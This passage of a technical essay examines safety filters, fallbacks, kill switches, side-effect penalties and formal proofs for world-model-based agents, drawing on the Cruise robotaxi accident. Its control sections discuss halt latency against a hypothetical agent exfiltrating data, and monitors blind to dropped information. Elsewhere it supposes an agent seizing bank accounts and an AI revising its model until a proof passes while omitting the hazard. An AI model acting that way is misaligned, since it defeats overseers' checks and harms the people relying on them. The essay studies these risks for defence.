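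A planner that only adds up guardrail costs has no such protection. At 30 metres per second, the same car needs 90 metres to stop, but a planner with a two-second horizon covers only the next 60 metres. If the obstacle is 80 metres away, driving on has a guardrail cost of zero although a crash is already certain. LeCun's critic is supposed to predict harm beyond the horizon, but it has to learn to do so. Designers could instead require every plan to end in the recoverable set, as control engineers often do, but they would need to know which states are in that set.

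The safety value $V$ in a latent safety filter is more permissive than a fixed backup because it accounts for every policy the robot could follow. For example, a car may still be able to swerve to safety when it is too late to brake. However, the backup is then a learned policy, like the one that left the wax on the hotplate, and its actions are those the world model predicts to be safe. Engineers can test braking on its own thousands of times without a world model.

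### When the filter misjudges the state

The guarantee applies to the true state, but the filter has only an estimate. As with the black ice, a filter that treats a wet road as dry brakes too late. If the brakes work half as well on the wet road, the filter still brakes only when the obstacle is 10.5 metres away, and the car hits it at 6.9 metres per second. A safety margin helps if somebody knows how large the error in the estimate can be.

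Other people can also push a system out of its recoverable set. The calculation assumed that the obstacle stays still. If a person might step out 3 metres ahead, the car has to travel at 5.5 metres per second or less, about 20 kilometres an hour, even on an empty street. Designers have to decide which actions by other people the set should account for, because the car could not drive at all if the set accounted for every possible action.

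Errors in the backup also matter. Mootz and colleagues prove that if their filter accepts at most 2 per cent of hazardous actions, the system has at most a 2 per cent chance of leaving the recoverable set in one step. Refused actions add nothing to that figure because a refusal triggers the backup, and the proof assumes that the backup works.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco by carrying out a fallback routine that the company had deployed for use after collisions. Because this routine was not a latent safety filter, the accident is evidence about fallbacks in general, but not about judging danger from a world model's latent states.

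Cruise (2024) commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian, and she landed about 6.5 metres in front of the taxi, which was travelling at 8.2 metres per second. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided hitting her only if it had sent a brake command by that moment, 0.78 seconds before contact. It sent the command half a second later and had barely slowed when it struck her. Exponent thinks a human driver probably couldn't have avoided the collision either.

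The fallback caused what happened next. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, and to pull over into the outermost lane after a less severe side impact. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so it selected the pull-over response. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not treat the spot as an acceptable stopping place.

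The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour with the woman underneath. It stopped again because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

One cautious rule was in place but didn't help. When choosing its response, the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so losing track of what it had hit made no difference. But it was wrong about where the person was, and no rule covered uncertainty about her location.

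Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault. Any fallback has this problem to some degree, because it runs rarely and in unusual conditions, and so is tested much less in use than the behaviour it replaces.

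The recall covered 950 vehicles. With the new software, the taxi would have stayed where it was. *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says that Cruise has since stopped operating.

Standing still can also be dangerous. Cruise's taxis had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the decision to have cars pull over automatically. The industry calls such a stop a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. A car shouldn't stop in its lane when an ambulance is behind it or pull over when a person is under it, so the software has to detect which situation it is in before choosing between the two.

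A general agent with several fallbacks would have the same difficulty, because it would use its world model to choose among them. If that model is wrong enough about the situation that the agent needs a fallback, the agent may well choose the wrong one.

### What would play the part of braking?

Trading is probably the closest match. Suppose an agent holds shares worth $P$, can sell them at a rate of $s$ per minute, and the price drops by a fraction $r$ of its starting level every minute while it sells. Getting out costs about

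$$\text{loss}=\frac{r\,P^2}{2s}$$

which has the same form as a stopping distance, with the size of the position in place of speed. If the agent can sell €1 million a minute and the price falls by 1 per cent a minute, a €6 million position costs €180,000 to leave and a €12 million position €720,000. A firm that can bear a loss of €200,000 has a recoverable set, namely all positions up to about €6.3 million. A market panic is the wet road. If the price falls by 5 per cent a minute and the agent can sell only half as fast, leaving the €6 million position costs €1.8 million.

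An agent that writes software can work on a copy and discard it. In a chemistry laboratory, the fallback might be to stop adding reagents but keep the cooling on. A fallback is harder to find for an agent that negotiates. Making no further offers avoids new commitments, but the other side will interpret the silence, and an offer already on the table may expire.

### Stopping

The most obvious fallback is to switch the agent off, and developers have built fast ways to do it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a system connected to all the computing jobs where the company's research models produce output. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If the system itself goes down, the output stops too, just as a good industrial brake stops the machine when the brake fails.

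Those 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to intervene. Suppose an agent is sending 10 terabytes of confidential data out of a company at one gigabyte per second, which takes almost three hours. If monitoring needs five minutes to raise an alarm and staff need another five to decide, about 6 per cent of the data will have left before the halt. A stolen password can be sent in a fraction of a second, so the halt would come too late. An agent that issues ten commands a second can issue 350 more during the 35 seconds alone.

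Very slow harms leave plenty of time to halt the agent, but they may go unnoticed for months. A fast stop is therefore most useful against harms that build up over minutes or hours and are obvious early on, such as a large data transfer or a runaway series of purchases.

Stopping the agent's output also doesn't stop what it has already set in motion. A copying program that it started earlier may have to be stopped separately. If a trading agent buys €10 million of one share and is about to sell €10 million of a similar one to offset the risk, a halt between the two trades leaves the firm exposed, and it would lose €500,000 if the share it bought fell 5 per cent. In the laboratory, a halt that also turns off the cooling could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. In terms of recoverable sets, "switched off" belongs in $\mathcal T$ only if the situation stays safe with nobody acting.

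### Asking a person

Asking for help is a complete fallback only if the agent can wait safely for the answer. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already dragging the woman by then. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision before it moves again. This is a sensible rule for a car that has already stopped, but it wouldn't help an agent whose reaction vessel will overheat in two minutes, or one whose negotiating deadline passes while the manager is asleep.

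The person also has to understand the situation. Cruise's remote staff had live pictures and sound, and one of them described hearing the bumps. Yet Koopman recounts that the company, relying on their input, first classed the accident as a minor collision and took two hours to raise it to a major one. The 14-second video that the car sent three minutes after the impact showed the collision but not the dragging. A person who has only the agent's own account of a mistake would be in the same position.

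### Allowing only reversible actions

Designers could avoid the need for a special fallback by restricting the agent to actions it can undo. Before each action, the agent would check that it could return to the present state within, say, ten steps. It could then always undo its recent steps as a backup. Programmers already work this way when they keep old versions of their code, and an office agent could save its letters as drafts for a person to send.

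The check is only as reliable as the model's representation of what has changed. A hospital agent that turns off a ventilator can turn it back on ten minutes later, but the patient may have died by then. If the latent state includes the switch but not the patient, the check will count the action as reversible because the switch can be returned to its old position.

Undoing an action can also take too long. An agent that deletes a hospital's medication records may be able to restore them from a backup in six hours, but patients could miss urgent doses in the meantime. A stricter rule would require the agent to undo an action before harm occurs, but the agent would then have to predict the harm, and the rule was meant to make that prediction unnecessary.

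Much useful work, such as making a payment, giving an injection or signing a contract, is irreversible or hard to reverse. An agent that is only allowed to prepare these actions leaves people to carry them out. This works very well in many jobs because preparation takes most of the time, but it loses its value when the agent prepares more than people can check.

### Penalising side effects

A softer approach permits irreversible actions but charges for them. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It compares the state $x$ that results from the agent's action with a baseline state $b$ that would have come about if the agent had done nothing:

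$$d(x,b)=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\{0,\;R(b,s)-R(x,s)\}$$

$S$ is the set of all possible states, and $R(b,s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $b$ to $s$. $R$ is 1 if the agent is already in $s$, 0 if it can never get there, and in this example $0.9$ if the trip takes one step. Suppose a mug can be intact on the counter, intact on the table, or broken. One step takes it from either intact state to any other state, and it starts on the counter. Moving it to the table makes the counter slightly harder to reach, for a penalty of $0.1/3$, or about 0.03. Breaking it makes both intact states permanently unreachable, for a penalty of $(1+0.9)/3$, or about 0.63. The penalty for breaking the mug is therefore much larger, even though nobody specified that broken mugs are bad.

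Alexander Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation works with goals instead of states. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can even be random, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$P(x,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(x,a)-Q_i(x,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(x,a)$ is how much of goal $i$ the agent could achieve after taking action $a$ in state $x$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent has two auxiliary goals and could achieve 5 and 8 points on them if it did nothing. An ordinary order for gloves would change these to 5.1 and 7.9, for a penalty of 0.2. Gaining control of the hospital's bank accounts would raise them to 9 and 12, for a penalty of 8. The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, so it discourages the agent from acquiring power, one of the dangers Byrnes raises about LeCun's design.

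Both methods are attractive for an open-ended environment because they need no list of harms. But relative reachability, like Hu's danger score, would have trouble rating the letter that reveals a diagnosis to an employer as worse than a routine appointment letter, since nobody can unsend either. Attainable utility preservation may penalize neither letter, because sending one hardly changes what the agent itself could achieve. Both teams tested their methods mainly in small grid worlds, where such cases don't arise.

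The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues showed that an agent that compares the world with its starting state has an incentive to stop other people from making irreversible changes, such as eating their dinner. Comparing with what would have happened without the agent can be worse. An agent that rescues a vase from the end of a conveyor belt may then break it, because the vase would have broken without the agent. They proposed comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

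That solution works properly only if doing nothing is safe. If an agent is in charge of a reaction that will overheat and start a fire unless someone adjusts the cooling, the do-nothing baseline already includes the fire, so an action that also leads to a fire gets no added penalty for it. Side-effect penalties therefore need a safe fallback to exist already and can't supply a missing one. A large enough task gain can also outweigh them, as it can any other penalty.

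### Where a fallback can be specified

A designer can specify a safe fallback if the work has a resting state that stays safe without the agent, and if the agent can reach that state before harm occurs. The agent must also be able to tell which fallback the situation calls for, unless one fallback suits them all. Four kinds of work differ a good deal on these points:

| Work | Fallback | Adequate when | Inadequate when |
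|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Discard the copy | Nothing has left the test environment | Customers already use the new version |
| Trading | Sell everything | Positions are small and buyers plentiful | Prices fall faster than the agent can sell |
| Running a laboratory | Stop adding reagents, keep cooling | Chemists know the reaction | The reaction is new |
| Negotiating | Make no more offers | There is no deadline | Silence or delay does the damage |

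In the favourable cases, people have arranged the surroundings so that a simple fallback is enough. A position limit, a test environment and a flask too small to do much damage all enlarge the recoverable set, and none of them depends on the agent's world model. This supports the case for guardrail costs, because designers can define a fallback for many kinds of routine work without solving the general problem. It also suggests deploying agents first on work that people can interrupt at any moment.

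In the remaining cases, other people depend on the agent's next action. An agent that dispatches ambulances or balances an electricity grid can't simply stop, and its best fallback is to hand over to people or to a simpler system that can do the job. Handing over to people works only while they are ready to take over. In the first year, experienced dispatchers might do so within a minute. After the agent has made nearly every decision for ten years, few of them may remain, and those who do will be out of practice. The system would then have left its recoverable set, even though no single decision by the agent had violated a guardrail.

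## Could a proof replace trust in the world model?

Engineers can prove that a braking car will stop in time, provided its brakes are as strong as the proof assumes. A safety proof for a learned system is also conditional. If the world model's error stays below some bound and the system starts in a given region, the system never enters the failure set. A computer can check that the conclusion follows from these conditions, but somebody still has to find out whether they hold in a real kitchen or hospital.

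### How much room an error needs

Suppose the kitchen robot slides a mug along the counter, and the failure set is every position past the edge. At each step the model mispredicts the mug's movement by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $e_t$ be the gap between the real and predicted positions after $t$ steps, starting from zero. An existing gap may also grow or shrink by a factor $\rho$ during each step, so

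$$e_{t+1}\le\rho\,e_t+\varepsilon\quad\text{and therefore}\quad e_H\le\varepsilon\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{H-1})$$

If every position in a plan of $H$ steps is farther from the edge than this sum, the mug stays on the counter. With an error of 2 millimetres per step, the plan needs these margins:

| Horizon | Gap shrinks by a fifth per step ($\rho=0.8$) | Gap persists ($\rho=1$) | Gap grows by a tenth per step ($\rho=1.1$) |
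|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 7 mm | 10 mm | 12 mm |
| 20 steps | 10 mm | 40 mm | 115 mm |
| 50 steps | 10 mm | 100 mm | 2.3 m |

Doubling the error doubles every margin. The effect of the horizon depends on $\rho$. If the robot keeps correcting its estimate of the mug's position, a margin of 10 millimetres is enough for any horizon, but if errors compound, the robot needs more than two metres of clear counter to plan five seconds ahead.

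### Two margins for a latent model

A robot that plans with latent states needs a guarantee about the physical world. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out when a guarantee carries over. They use a barrier function $\phi$, which is positive in the region where the system should stay. According to the model, the controller never lets $\phi$ fall faster than $\alpha\phi$, so the fall slows to nothing at the boundary. In reality the latent state moves a little differently. If the difference is at most $\gamma$ and the slope of $\phi$ is at most $L$, then

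$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,\phi-L\gamma$$

At $\phi=-L\gamma/\alpha$ the right side is zero, so $\phi$ can't fall any further. Adding a margin of $L\gamma/\alpha$, which is proportional to the model's error, therefore keeps the system safe.

Lutkus and colleagues tested this on two simulated cars that had to stay 4.5 units apart. With $L=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=2$ the margin is 0.5, so the controller enforced a distance of 5. The cars stayed far enough apart even when a disturbance always pushed them together. But the researchers wrote the encoder and the model for this test by hand. For a cart balancing a pole, they trained both and had to estimate $L$ and $\gamma$ from a grid of sample points, which they acknowledge isn't a rigorous verification.

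Their safety theorem also requires that no unsafe physical state share a latent state with the certified region. *Latent Safety Filters* puts a number on what happens when this fails. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety of physical state $x$, negative if $x$ is unsafe. For each latent state, the designer picks one physical state as a reference and makes sure that $\phi$ doesn't overstate its safety. Let $D$ be the most that true safety can drop between a reference and any other reachable state with the same latent state. Then a system that starts within the first margin satisfies

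$$h(x)\ge-\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+D\Big)$$

In the paper's small example, the model is exact, so the first margin is zero. The barrier value is 0.5, and a quantity the encoder drops can lower true safety by up to 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1. If the hidden quantity decays more slowly, true safety can fall to zero while the barrier value is still 0.5.

Sometimes no margin is large enough. *Latent Safety Filters* constructs a system whose encoder drops a quantity that grows by itself and leaves no trace in the latent state, as in Toso and colleagues' two-variable example. In this system the quantity also lowers safety without limit, so no certificate computed from the latent state exists, and no monitor that receives only latent states and actions can detect the failure. A company's undisclosed debts could be such a quantity for a purchasing agent, because they grow with interest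 and appear in none of the files the agent receives. If insurance capped the losses, a very cautious certificate would be possible.

In experiments on a cart with a pole, the model's error was a poor guide to the second margin. The researchers trained 30 ordinary encoders and 30 that also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The second group had a higher average model error (1.29 against 0.96), yet the estimated margins left a usable safe region for 29 of its 30 encoders and for none of the 29 ordinary ones tested. The controllers kept the cart on its track with 59 of the 60 encoders, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence of danger. The result also depends on the choice of $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ instead of 4, only 3 of the 30 encoders in the second group had a usable region.

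These encoders received the exact physical state, which a camera can't supply. Mootz and colleagues point out that both margins require the true state, but in practice engineers have only logged actions labelled safe or unsafe. *From Points to Sets* (2026) handles uncertainty about the state by checking the barrier over a whole set of latent states, because a good value at one point doesn't guarantee safety.

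### Bounds from data

The error $\gamma$ is a worst case over every state, so no sample can establish it. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses conformal calibration on held-out recordings to set a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Its planner carries each step's possible error forward through the model, adds up the effects, and accepts a plan only if the constraint holds by at least that total. The planner also chooses feedback corrections that keep the total small, and it stays in a region of latent states common in the calibration data.

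To keep the chance of leaving the predicted range below $\delta$ over $T$ steps, the method limits the chance at each step to $\delta/T$. Long horizons therefore need a lot of data. The error bound is infinite without at least 399 calibration examples for a 5 per cent limit over 20 steps, or 99,999 for a 1 per cent limit over 1,000 steps.

The margins made a large difference on two of three simulated tasks, each with 35 combinations of start and goal:

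| Share of runs that kept the constraint | With margins | Same constraint, no margins | Plain latent filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with a limited joint angle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper that must stay low | 94% | 25–31% | 0% |
| Rope that must avoid an obstacle | 100% | 69–78% | 37% |

This is good evidence that allowing for model error helps. It is a weaker test of the guarantee, since 35 runs without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of 8 per cent. The theorem also assumes exchangeability, which can break if the planner tends to select plans that the model gets wrong. It further assumes that departures from the plan follow a linear approximation of the model. A separate classifier, trained on images labelled by the simulator, determines which latent states count as violating the constraint. Nath and colleagues did move a rope with two real arms, but without any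 safety constraint.

### Constants that nobody knows

Engineers often tune a controller on the machine it will run, and some settings would damage the machine. Safe Bayesian optimisation is meant to find good settings without trying a harmful one. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This gives a predicted performance $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for each setting $x$, and the algorithm relies on the lower bound

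$$\mu(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x)$$

to decide which settings are safe. The theory supplies a value of $\beta$ that makes this bound hold with high probability. But to compute it, the user must know a limit on the norm of the unknown performance function, a single number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Most users skip the calculation and set $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tests the consequences on an artificial function whose norm is known, with 10,000 runs for each version:

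| How the user sets $\beta$ | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Customary value of 2 | 2,862 |
| From the theory, with the true norm | 0 |
| From the theory, with a norm that is too small | 1,338 |

In the last row, the theorem's upper bound on the failure rate was 1 per cent, but the actual rate was 13 per cent. The mathematics was correct, but one number in its assumptions was wrong. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) says that engineers currently have no way to derive a reliable limit on the norm from what they know about a machine. Choosing a huge limit to be safe doesn't work either, because the algorithm then classifies almost every new setting as dangerous and stops exploring.

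They instead base safety on the maximum slope, which engineers understand better. Suppose a setting scores 5, the measurement is off by at most 0.5, and any score below 3 is unsafe. If the score can't change by more than 2 per unit of the setting, every setting within $(5-0.5-3)/2=0.75$ units is safe. But if the true maximum slope is 4, a setting 0.75 units away could score as low as 1.5. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and develops a method that estimates the norm from data. Measurements alone can't determine the maximum slope or the norm, because the function might have a spike between measured points.

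The constants $L$, $\gamma$ and $D$ in the latent certificates raise the same problem. For a robot, physics limits how sharply outcomes vary with actions, because a motor has a top speed and a mug can travel only so far in a tenth of a second. A hospital agent has no such limit. For example, deleting one letter from a prescription, so that "mg" becomes "g", multiplies the dose by a thousand.

### Guaranteed safe AI

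*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for proofs about general agents. Yoshua Bengio, whose argument about goals LeCun later answered, is a co-author. In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability of failure under that model.

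Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance, because testers may miss a failure that users find within a day. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

The plan would fill a gap in LeCun's proposal, where nothing establishes that the predicted futures include every relevant harm. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all effects that matter to the specification, and say it should err on the side of caution. They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would offer. A trained black-box simulator, which describes LeCun's world model fairly well, is one step above having no model. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws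 of physics rank higher still.

One objection is that a proof only moves the trust to the world model. If the model omits slippery floors, a flawless proof can still certify a robot that slips. Dalrymple and colleagues answer a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They say the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe over $n$ steps is safe with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, that bound is 98 per cent for 20 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. The calculation shows how the guarantee weakens as plans get longer, but using it requires knowing another constant, $\varepsilon$.

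They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must have an accurate model of the world, so such models are possible. This has some force against a sceptic who fears a highly capable, scheming AI. It doesn't cover accidents, where a system can do great harm because its model is wrong, as the Cruise taxi did. And a model accurate enough for a system to carry out a plan may still omit the plan's effects on bystanders.

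Their most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a written model at least lets people criticise those beliefs. This is a strong reason to write the model down, but a weaker one to rely on the final probability, particularly if a neural network supplied the model. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises.

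People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible human behaviours and proving that the system is safe under all of them, without predicting which will occur. For the kitchen robot, the set might contain every movement a guest's arm can make, and the robot would stay out of reach. For an agent that writes to patients, if the set contained every possible misreading, no letter could be proved safe. A smaller set would leave some misreadings outside the proof.

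### Smaller worlds

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to have only enough detail for the specification. The specification can also require the system to stay where the model is known to be accurate. Their near-term examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a program translated into another language with a proof that it still behaves the same way. A medical diagnosis agent is at the other extreme, since its world model would have to include the human body.

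One proposal for self-driving cars is to add monitors that check whether the proof's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup if they don't. This is sensible and would catch a car leaving the roads it was approved for. But a monitor needs its own sensors or encoder to detect information that the agent's encoder has dropped.

By late 2026, the latent certificates were probably the closest results for an agent of LeCun's type. They provide bounds relative to a learned model, for systems such as a cart with a pole and a simulated rope. None uses a world model that experts have audited, or a specification nearly as broad as avoiding harm to people.

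### When AI writes the proofs

The verifier, at least, has become much more practical. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to train AI systems to do the specialised work of formal proof. AI systems now prove open research conjectures and write the proofs in a form a computer can check. Nobody has to trust the AI that found such a proof, because a few hundred lines of code that people wrote and can read can be enough to check it.

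A proof helps most where the model and the thing it describes are nearly the same. A programming language has exact rules, so a proof about a program covers almost everything the program can do. Attackers have still broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

Even with better provers, most of the work of modelling a kitchen or a hospital remains. A proof checker will accept a valid proof that assumes "the error is at most 0.01" even if the real error is 0.5. AI can help by drafting world models as readable programs, suggesting specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict. People or experiments must then test the drafts against the world. If the same AI system is allowed to revise the model until a proof succeeds, it could end up with a model that omits the hazard, much as a planner can end up with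 a plan whose danger the model misses. Designers should therefore finalize the model and the specification before the search for a proof begins, and have someone else test them.

A general agent could benefit soonest from proofs about the software around it. Engineers could prove that a hospital's payment program never sends a payment above €1,000 without a signed approval, whatever the agent predicts or intends. That proof needs an exact model of the payment program but no model of suppliers or patients. The program could still send a thousand payments of €999 unless it also limited the total.
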